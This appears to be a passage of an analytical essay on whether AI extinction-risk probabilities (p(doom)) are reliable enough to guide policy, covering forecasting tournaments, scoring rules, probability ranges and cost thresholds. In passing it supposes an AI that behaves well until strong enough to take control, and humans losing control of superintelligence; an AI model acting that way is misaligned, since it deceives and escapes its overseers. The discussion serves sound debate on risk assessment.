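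An insurer who prices a driver's risk chooses a reference class, such as drivers in the same city, and counts their accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the choice always takes some intuition, so the lack of a reference class for AI is a matter of degree. Choosing a different class might change a driver's estimated risk by a fifth. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the two main uncertainties: whether anyone will build a superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

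Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that other serious dangers also lack a clear reference class. She cited the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting the 2024 American election using only the contests held before the voting system changed in 1804. Acton still thought the attempt worthwhile, because it makes people consider which steps would raise the risk. The comparison shows that governments sometimes have to act on poor evidence, but it doesn't improve the evidence about AI, and nuclear weapons, unlike unfriendly AI, already exist and have a history.

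A large body of data can also be nearly useless. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Attacks become rarer at a steady rate as the number of deaths rises. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. The blogger advises readers not to take this estimate very seriously. The known attacks cover three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension covers about seven more. If the trend line curved very slightly downwards, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller. AI has killed far fewer people than terrorism has, and most of the worry about AI is about systems that don't exist yet.

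A good theory can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers know how often small asteroids hit the Earth and can use physics to estimate the damage from an asteroid's energy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept risk estimates of that kind because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The closest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power human-level AI needs, which usually starts from uncertain assumptions about the brain. Even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

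The evidence for the six premises in Carlsmith's decomposition varies in strength. As of 2026, there is good evidence that companies have strong incentives to build very capable systems, but little evidence about how often such systems would permanently disempower humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the overall probability depends on the least certain premises. But they regard grounding as a matter of degree, so they also need to explain how much grounding a policy requires, and why a cheap policy should require as much as an expensive one.

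### Judgement and its errors

Without past cases or a theory, the forecaster has to rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, participants' estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more after months of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligence. They also think that a good forecasting record on other subjects is no evidence of skill on this one.

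titotal explains why the errors can be so large. Someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania can still rule out 20 billion, and would probably have heard if the country were as small as Vatican City. The worst possible guess is therefore wrong by about five orders of magnitude. A probability has no such lower limit, because one in a thousand and one in a trillion are both possible answers.

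Avoiding extreme probabilities out of modesty can make a guess worse. titotal imagines asking a friend who knows little about volcanoes for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 per cent sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5 per cent. The scientific estimate is about 0.007 per cent, so his guess is roughly 700 times too high. If he used the same rule for 100 unfamiliar disasters, he would have to expect about five of them within 50 years. Alexander's warnings against extreme confidence are sound for someone who has weighed the evidence, but they don't make ignorance a reason to believe that a risk is substantial.

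A bad guess can also spread, because people anchor on well-known estimates. titotal thinks that if a prominent thinker gives a new danger a probability of 5 per cent, that may come to look like the moderate opinion, when 0.1 per cent might just as easily have become the moderate opinion. titotal concludes that the estimates are too uncertain to be informative.

Hickman instead attributes the disagreement to people having different information and interpreting it differently, and argues that combining their estimates draws on all of it. Her example is a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Press commentary in the winter of 2021–22 was divided, and one headline two weeks before the invasion said it would not happen. The forecasters' combined estimate rose from 34 per cent in mid-December to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24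 February. The result is impressive but doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasting works for geopolitics. Troops were gathering at a border, and the forecasters could draw on many earlier wars.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that errors in estimates of AI risk mostly make them too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can show commitment. But titotal mentions that people also tend to expect the future to resemble the present and to avoid distressing information, which would make their estimates too low. Employees of AI companies also have a financial reason to believe that their products are safe. The selection of people who give estimates is a good reason to trust the average estimate less, but it doesn't show how far to lower it, or even that it should be lower.

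### Reasons a government can defend

The political premise would matter even if the estimates were somewhat better. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, many people lose something useful, and they are entitled to a better explanation than a forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent.

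Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the existential risk. One reader of the essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Hickman similarly argued that words they use, such as "negligible", are also estimates, only less precise ones, and that a policy that suits "a range of possible estimates" has to suit some particular range.

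Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this in a footnote. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, so supporters of restrictions have to justify their numbers and opponents don't. This rule is reasonable when people risk only their own safety, but less convincing when a company's project might endanger everyone. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz compared AI executives to the bankers of 2008, because the people who carry most of the risk don't make the decisions. The people who carry the risk can ask for a justification too, and reasonable people can also reject the belief that the danger is negligible.

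But a government can give its reasons without a probability of extinction. It can defend compulsory security tests by pointing to the break-in at Hugging Face, which any voter can understand. Another reader imagined a spaceship of giant aliens landing on Earth. Nobody would have the data to estimate a p(doom), but most people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the population until it knew more about them. So Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that the numbers can't justify a restriction, but wrong to conclude that nothing else can.

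Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials learn much from the numbers. Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's figure were about a thousand times lower. Alexander's argument that percentages are clear depends on listeners understanding what they imply, and Khan's remark suggests that some don't.

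### The criticism since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their alternative in a longer essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. According to a summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they want governments to focus on resilience, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm, and on research that reduces uncertainty.

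In 2026 they republished their first essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface in which they call the new estimates "no more rigorous" than the old ones. In it, they explain that they mainly want policymakers to understand that these particular numbers don't come from a tested model. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they consider numerical forecasts good in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

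Journalists were blunter after Hubinger's post that September. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and wrote that combining many baseless numbers produces a single baseless number. That is true if the forecasters know nothing or share the same errors, but not if each knows a little and their errors partly cancel. Like the Los Angeles Times, she moved Hubinger's deadline forward, in her case to 2030.

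Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but adds that it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects more specifically that most of the insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect the disaster to come. A forecaster who splits the risk into stages can reduce this problem by giving more weight to specialists at each stage. For example, a biologist's estimate of whether an engineered disease could kill everyone should count for more than a programmer's.

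Véliz writes that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless", yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than a group that gave AI a 30 per cent chance of killing most of humanity by 2200. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer the superforecasters' figures, to the extent that they trust any. These critics consider a high risk less plausible than a low one, which is itself a rough judgement of probability. They object mainly to the precision and authority of the published figures.

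Others think the argument over numbers distracts from better questions. Harford retells a story about strategic planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's total demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have long disputed predictions of environmental catastrophe, recommends examining the routes to disaster and the assumptions behind each figure. This is good advice for forecasters too, because decomposing p(doom), despite its faults, lets critics challenge the routes that a single number hides.

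### Invented numbers and plain judgement

Yudkowsky warned against made-up probabilities long before most of these critics. He wrote in his 2008 essay *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, "Numbers should come from numbers." He believes the laws of probability always apply, but people often can't do the calculations. A baseball player who tried to calculate a probability for every spot where the ball might land would fail to catch it. The player does better relying on a wordless feel for the ball.

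Yudkowsky's main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. A conference speaker estimated at least a 1-in-1,000 chance that the physicists' safety argument contained a mistake and, if it did, at least a 1-in-1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world, for a combined risk of at least one in a million. Yudkowsky would have accepted the same argument without numbers, that the physicists might be wrong and nobody knows what would happen then. He objected that the figures made a guess look authoritative and gave the impression that another physics paper could settle the matter, although the speaker could have raised the same doubt about any paper. He preferred to discuss the general rule of banning any experiment whose safety is not absolutely certain, because that would bring more past cases to mind.

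The underlying idea is sound if people don't take it too far. Schneier's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* quotes an abstract that also uses the collider as a test case. According to the abstract, a risk estimate is suspect if the chance that its supporting argument is flawed is much larger than the risk it gives. If a safety argument gives a risk of one in a billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the total risk depends almost entirely on how likely the disaster is if the argument is flawed. A reader doesn't have to invent a figure for that likelihood to conclude that the argument doesn't establish a risk of one in a billion. Yudkowsky's criticism applies to people who do invent such a figure.

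Robin Hanson disagreed with him in the comments, pointing out that most reasoning about social questions doesn't start from numbers, so the advice would forbid nearly all figures on them. He recommended choosing a number anyway and changing it at the slightest sign that it doesn't fit one's other numbers. He thought the main danger was that people would cling to their first choice. Another commenter anticipated Kaufman's case for estimating the parts of a problem instead of guessing the total.

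Yudkowsky conceded that numbers can expose contradictions, and he found one in his own beliefs that he would probably never have noticed otherwise. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider. Yet he didn't think he could make a million statements as well supported as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only once. He didn't resolve the contradiction, because changing a belief merely for consistency could make him less accurate.

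Hickman gives an example of two people using numbers to find where they disagree. One puts the risk of extinction through AI at one in a million and the other at 10 per cent. If AI helped someone to shut down the American power grid for a day, the first would raise the estimate to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2 per cent. The second estimate rises so little because she already gave the attack an 80 per cent chance, while the first person gave it 1 per cent. They now know that they disagree about the likelihood of something they can watch for. Hickman's figures for the first person aren't quite consistent. Someone who gives the attack a 1 per cent chance, and would then put extinction at one in a thousand, must already put it at one in 100,000 or more, which is ten times the stated figure. The mistake supports Hickman's case for numbers, because nobody could have found it if the person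 had moved from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely".

Yudkowsky's comparison with baseball also has a weakness. Players have a reliable feel for the ball because they have caught thousands and seen immediately when they missed. Nobody has had such practice with superintelligence, so there is little reason to trust an intuition about it more than an explicit estimate. His warning is still useful against multiplying a few guesses and letting the product overrule everything else one believes, because when the product and the intuition disagree, either could be wrong.

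He said he generally wrote "maybe" and "probably" instead of made-up percentages. Shendruk's table of well-known people's p(doom) figures nevertheless lists him at more than 95 per cent.

### Ranges of probability

A forecaster who finds 5 per cent too exact and "I don't know" too vague can give a range, such as 1 to 20 per cent. She would then buy a ticket that pays $100 in a disaster for $1 or less, sell it for $20 or more, and do neither at prices in between. She considers her evidence too weak to choose one value in the range or to weight some values above others, so she does not average them.

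A range can show disagreement between a forecaster's models that a single number hides. If three equally credible models put the risk at 0.1, 1 and 30 per cent, the average is about 10 per cent. Someone told only that average would be unlikely to guess that two of the three models put the risk at 1 per cent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people's real beliefs about AI risk tend to be wide ranges, but that the usual methods of grading forecasts reward them for reporting the average.

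A person with a range can still learn, by applying Bayes' rule to every value in it. A likelihood ratio of 3, like Ada's for the Hugging Face break-in, turns a range of 1 to 20 per cent into about 3 to 43 per cent. But if her range includes everything between 0 and 100 per cent, it will still include everything between them after any evidence short of proof, because some values are so close to 0 or 100 that the evidence hardly changes them. She has to exclude some values before she can learn anything. A critic can then ask why her range starts at 1 per cent and not at 0.1, so using ranges makes the numbers less arbitrary but doesn't fully answer the objection.

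Ranges also make decisions harder. At a price of $10, buying the ticket is worthwhile at some values between 1 and 20 per cent but not at others. If she acts only when acting is worthwhile at every value, she will often do nothing, which is also a choice. If she always prepares for the worst value, she behaves as though the risk were 20 per cent and could have given that number instead of a range. If she uses a value from the middle, she is back to a single number.

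Refusing to choose a single probability can cost money as well. Suppose a person whose range for some claim is 30 to 70 per cent is offered two bets, one after the other. The first wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, and the second wins $15 if it is false and loses $10 if it is true. The first bet loses money on average if the probability is below 40 per cent, and the second does if it is above 60 per cent. If she rejects every bet that loses money on average at some probability in her range, she turns down both, although together they would have paid her $5 whether the claim was true or false. Anyone with a single probability would have accepted at least one of them.

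### When the exact number doesn't matter

Fortunately, people who have to decide something often don't need an exact probability. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *r* the fraction of the expected loss that the precaution removes. Without the precaution the expected loss is *pL*, so the precaution saves *rpL* on average. It is worth its cost if *rpL* is greater than *C*, or

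*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Two people whose estimates are both above it, or both below it, should make the same choice. In the following examples the loss is $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year.

| Precaution | Cost | Fraction of loss removed | Threshold | Someone at 1% | Someone at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety audits | $2 billion | 1% | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
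| A long pause in development | $5 trillion | 50% | 10% | No | Yes |

The two people can both support the audits without agreeing on *p*. The audits save $10 billion on average, five times their cost, according to the person at 1 per cent, and $200 billion according to the other. The pause saves $500 billion on average according to the first person and $10 trillion according to the second, so they have to settle who is right before they can agree on whether to support it.

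This supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, since a policy with a very low threshold is worthwhile for almost any estimate of *p*. But the formula also contains *r*, which can be as hard to estimate as *p*. If the audits removed only 0.01 per cent of the loss, their threshold would rise from 0.2 to 20 per cent. And if a precaution increases the danger, *r* is negative and no probability of disaster can justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions on AI development increase the danger, so they would oppose the pause even if they were convinced that *p* was 20 per cent. Much of their dispute with supporters of a pause is therefore about *r*, which a p(doom) figure doesn't include.

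The value of *r* also depends on which project a government wants to stop. In the race between Birch, Cedar and Elm, closing Elm removes about 28 per cent of the risk that the first AI is unfriendly. Closing Cedar removes about 2 per cent, and closing Birch increases the risk because more dangerous projects take its place. If each closure costs $1 trillion and these proportions hold, the threshold is about 4 per cent for Elm and 44 per cent for Cedar. No probability is high enough to justify closing Birch. An official who knows only the total risk therefore can't tell which closures are justified.

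### Pascal's wager

A loss of $100 trillion is far too low an estimate for human extinction. If each of the 8 billion people alive is valued at $1 million, *L* is $8 quadrillion, and the threshold for the pause falls from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The person who puts the risk at 1 per cent should then support the pause too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1 per cent risk appears to justify drastic measures, so they want much better evidence for that figure before anyone acts on it.

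In their 2026 essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor approve of such calculations for biological dangers and criticise governments for preparing too little. A 2019 report, published before the Covid pandemic, had warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to extend the method to extinction through AI, or to arguments that rest on the value of the distant future.

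Some people do include everyone who might ever live. If that makes *L* a million times larger again, the threshold for the pause falls to about one in 800 million, and if *L* is infinite, any probability above zero is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the wager of the French philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Even a careful estimate of *p* then no longer matters, and someone could use the same argument to demand almost anything by describing a terrible enough outcome.

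Most people who worry about AI don't need an argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a vast loss. Yudkowsky, as another of the essay's readers observed, thinks the risk is high. The same reader noted that small probabilities sometimes deserve attention, because nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power station to have a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking. But an engineer can support that figure with tests, while someone who gives AI a one-in-800-million chance of causing extinction can't distinguish that from one in a trillion.

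A vast *L* also magnifies the dangers of the precaution. A pause might prevent extinction by stopping a careless company, or cause it by leaving AI development to a secret project that nobody inspects. If a forecaster gives the first possibility two chances in a billion and the second three, the pause has a huge expected loss. Swapping the two guesses turns that into an equally large expected gain.

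## The objection that the numbers cannot be proved wrong

No event could show that three chances in a billion was the wrong guess and two the right one. Critics object to larger figures, such as a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, on similar grounds:

1. A probability above 0 and below 1 allows for both outcomes, so neither outcome contradicts it.
2. The first powerful AI can arrive only once, so nobody can compare the probability with a frequency.
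3. If that AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecast or collect a bet.
4. Nothing that happens can therefore prove the number wrong.

The first premise is true of every probability. A fair coin can land heads 100 times in a row, so that result doesn't strictly contradict the claim that the coin is fair. The philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that scientific theories have to be falsifiable, proposed that scientists treat a probability claim as refuted when the results would be improbable enough if the claim were true. The objection therefore depends on whether people can get such results about AI.

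A claim can have evidence for or against it even if nothing will ever settle it. If someone says that an undetectable spirit lives in a stone, every observation is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. But observations can support or undermine a forecast of extinction. Suppose Nora gives a 60 per cent chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2035, and Omar gives 2 per cent. If people are still alive in 2036, which Nora gave a 40 per cent chance and Omar 98 per cent, the likelihood ratio is about 2.5 in Omar's favour. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally credible should then give Omar's a credence of 71 per cent.

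This kind of evidence is weak and one-sided. Survival hardly helps to choose between Omar, who gave it a 98 per cent chance, and someone who gave it 99.9 per cent. And nobody could observe the outcome that would favour Nora.

Engineers might catch an unfriendly AI in time, so it is easier to check whether the first powerful AI is unfriendly. But in the race between Birch, Cedar and Elm, a forecaster gives each project a probability of building an unfriendly AI if it finishes first. Only one project can, so at least two of the three forecasts will never resolve.

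### Scoring a forecaster

Because one outcome shows so little, people usually judge forecasters by their records. The simplest test is calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events someone gives a 10 per cent chance should happen. But a calibrated forecaster can still be unhelpful. Suppose it rains on six days out of 20. Pat gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day. Quinn says 50 per cent on ten days, five of them rainy, and 10 per cent on the other ten, one of them rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Quinn's forecasts are more useful for choosing a day for a picnic.

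Scoring rules can measure that difference. The Brier score for one forecast is

(probability given to the event − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, written as a penalty, is

−ln(probability given to what happened).

Lower is better under both. Pat's average Brier score is 0.21 and Quinn's is 0.17, while their average logarithmic penalties are 0.61 and 0.51.

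Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Under the Brier rule, where lower is better, someone who believes that an event has a 10 per cent chance expects a score of 0.09 if she states 10 per cent and 0.13 if she states 30 per cent.

The two rules treat rare events very differently:

| Forecast | Brier score if the event doesn't happen | Brier score if it happens | Log penalty if it doesn't happen | Log penalty if it happens |
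|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a one-in-a-million chance does only slightly worse under the Brier score than one who gave it 1 per cent. Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster's penalty is three times the second's, and the penalty for a forecast of 0 is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this asymmetry makes it rational for an unsure forecaster to report the higher end of her range.

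That overstates the incentive, because a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the mean, as they say in a footnote. Suppose she thinks the risk lies between 0.01 and 10 per cent, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Her median is then about 0.3 per cent and her mean is 1.4 per cent. She should report 1.4 per cent, which is well above the median but far below the top of her range. That is also the fair price of her ticket, so the scoring rule hasn't distorted her answer.

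### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument about forecasters' track records. Imagine two forecasters, Faye and Gus, who both know the true probability of every event. Faye always states it. Gus does too, except that he says 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. Faye is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for her to have a 95 per cent chance of beating his logarithmic score. With the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare dangers.

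These numbers depend on two assumptions. The first is that Faye and Gus answer separate sets of questions, so one of them may get easier questions. The second is that every probability from 0 to 100 per cent is equally common, so Faye and Gus differ on only one question in a hundred.

Suppose instead that they answer the same questions, all with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 per cent. If the true probability is *p*, Gus's expected logarithmic penalty is higher than Faye's by

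*p* ln(*p* / 0.01) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / 0.99).

The average of this over all values of *p* from 0 to 0.01 is 0.0025. The actual difference varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. After *N* questions, Faye's expected lead is 0.0025*N*, and luck typically changes it by 0.05√*N*. For a 95 per cent chance that she is ahead, the expected lead has to be 1.645 times the typical effect of luck:

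0.0025*N* = 1.645 × 0.05√*N*, so √*N* ≈ 33 and *N* ≈ 1,100.

This calculation assumes that chance variation follows a bell curve, which is slightly optimistic when so few of the events happen. Correcting for that raises the answer to about 1,400.

Under the original assumptions, the same method gives about 2 billion questions. Faye's expected lead shrinks to 0.000025 per question, and the standard deviation grows to about 0.7 because chance no longer affects both forecasters' scores in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a hundred million is lower because their formula leaves out constant factors.

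| Questions | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets, all probabilities equally common | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same set, all probabilities equally common | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Same set, all true probabilities below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

A single forecaster's calibration is even easier to check. If she gives each of 300 independent events a 1 per cent chance and is right, the probability that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If none happens, her probabilities for rare events have probably been too high. For a forecaster who gives 10 per cent each time, 29 events are enough for the same test. Many published p(doom) figures are around 10 per cent or higher, so the rarity of the event is not the main obstacle to testing them.

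Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an average score over ordinary questions can hide errors about rare ones. Forecasters can also improve their average by choosing easy questions, as *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 can protect it by skipping a question whose true probability she knows is 30 per cent, because her expected score on that question is 0.21, which is worse. Comparing forecasters on identical questions is therefore safer.

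The more serious difficulty is that the test questions have to resemble the question about AI. A forecaster's record on 300 floods, coups and bank failures would show whether they exaggerate rare dangers in general, but much less about their forecasts of unfriendly AI, for which there is no good reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. The election record would not be a good reason to believe the announcement.

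Questions about AI accidents would be closer to the subject of unfriendly AI, but their outcomes would be less independent, since one unexpected advance could cause many of the accidents. If the correlation between any two outcomes were only 0.05, 300 questions would provide about as much information as 19 independent ones.

### The tournament's short-run results

The tournament of 2022 included short-run questions as well as questions about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with what happened. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities that the two groups gave to the progress AI actually made:

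| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters would have given all four together a chance of about one in 32,000, and the experts about one in 500. But AI scores tend to improve together, so the results may be closer to one surprise than to four. Counting only the olympiad gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 4 in the experts' favour, compared with 65 for four independent results.

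An earlier experiment, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), supports the same conclusion. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Scores on tests such as MATH were far higher than most AI experts and superforecasters expected. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

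In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses two explanations for forecasters' errors about AI. They may have made one large mistake about AI progress between 2022 and 2026, which affected all their answers and need not continue. Or their usual method, which starts from historical frequencies and adjusts a little, may work worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as the steady gains from larger models. If the second explanation is right, it gives a reason to distrust superforecasters' low estimates of the danger, which rely on the same method.

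The superforecasters gave a much higher risk of extinction when they assumed that somebody would develop AGI by 2070. If they underestimated the speed of progress, then by their own reasoning they should raise their overall estimates of that risk. They should raise them a lot only if better test scores make AGI by that date much more likely.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but not on the other subjects. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

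The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were therefore neither especially worried nor especially calm, so their record is no help in choosing between 3 and 0.38 per cent. A stronger correlation might appear on questions where the two sides make different predictions, because the results can't support one side over the other if worried and unworried people expect the same things by 2025.

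Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change would score well until a catastrophe happened, so a good score on such questions is poor evidence that someone could predict one.

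More results will come in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour if he does say so, but only about 1.1 in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't.

### Forecasting other forecasters

Forecasts about 2100 can't yet be checked against outcomes, so for questions beyond 2030 the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into independent groups and paying each person according to how close their forecasts are to the other group's median.

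They illustrate the incentive with a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always models carefully, and expect careful modelling to lead everyone to the same answer, they have to do it too to win.

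To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to predict such things as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices on 30 June. One group competed for prizes for the most accurate predictions, a second competed to come closest to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win only by lottery. The first two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the third's. When Karger and colleagues also scored how well people judged their own uncertainty, the second group was slightly less accurate than the first.

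The test conditions favoured the method. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants predicted the answers of a panel of known expert forecasters, which probably gave them a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting people of similar skill would have. The questions also had good evidence behind them, so the truth was the easiest answer to agree on. For questions about AI in 2100, a published median may be easier to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor think future participants may start from the tournament's own results and adjust them slightly. If everyone privately believes the probability is 10 per cent but expects the others to say 1 per cent, they can all say 1 per cent and get perfect scores.

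Karger and colleagues acknowledge several problems, including laziness, collusion and private information. They hope large teams will solve the problem of private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 per cent. This works for a newspaper article in an uncommon language but not for a company secret. An engineer who knows that Elm skips its safety tests would be rewarded for ignoring that fact, unless she expects the other team to know it too.

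Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the fifth of each group who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risk estimates in the tournament than their group as a whole. The best superforecasters' median estimate for extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for all superforecasters. The best experts' median was 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for all experts, but that top group had only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage may come from familiarity.

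Reciprocal scoring can help in judging which project is most dangerous, because it can grade a forecast about Cedar's AI even if Birch finishes first. The grade depends on other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues used it in a similar way to estimate how 13 policies would affect Covid deaths, although nobody could observe the same country with and without each policy.

Researchers can also study such forecasts in a game they can replay. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. The researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This may show whether a forecaster can tell cause from coincidence, but skill at forecasting the game might not carry over to forecasting what companies building AI will do.

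### Smaller harms as indicators

Tetlock usually dealt with vague predictions by choosing an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that waiting is not a satisfactory test when the prediction is that everyone will die. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, says that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and that good short-run substitutes are hard to find. To address this, AIRO, the outlook that uses AI forecasters, includes losses small enough for people to survive and observe.

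AI forecasters suit this approach because they can answer thousands of identical questions cheaply, which makes a test with 1,400 unlikely events practical. But the test supports forecasts of large disasters only if skill at predicting small ones carries over. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance that AI kills at least a thousand people by 2050, and a 2 per cent chance that it kills at least a billion. Her figures imply that one in 20 disasters with at least a thousand deaths will reach a billion. Even if many tests show that she predicts disasters with a thousand deaths well, the true proportion could be one in 20,000.

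Worried and unworried people also have to disagree about how likely the smaller disaster is. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage a slightly higher chance than the experts did. If such a disaster happens, that alone will be little reason to prefer the experts' higher estimates of extinction.

Indicators of this kind are probably most useful for misuse and ordinary accidents, which are likely to range from small to large. An AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control would cause few small disasters beforehand, so years without accidents would be consistent with both safety and this kind of danger.

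### Bets that pay before the event

A person who expects the world to end can bet on it by taking her winnings in advance and paying them back if she is wrong. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unfriendly AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

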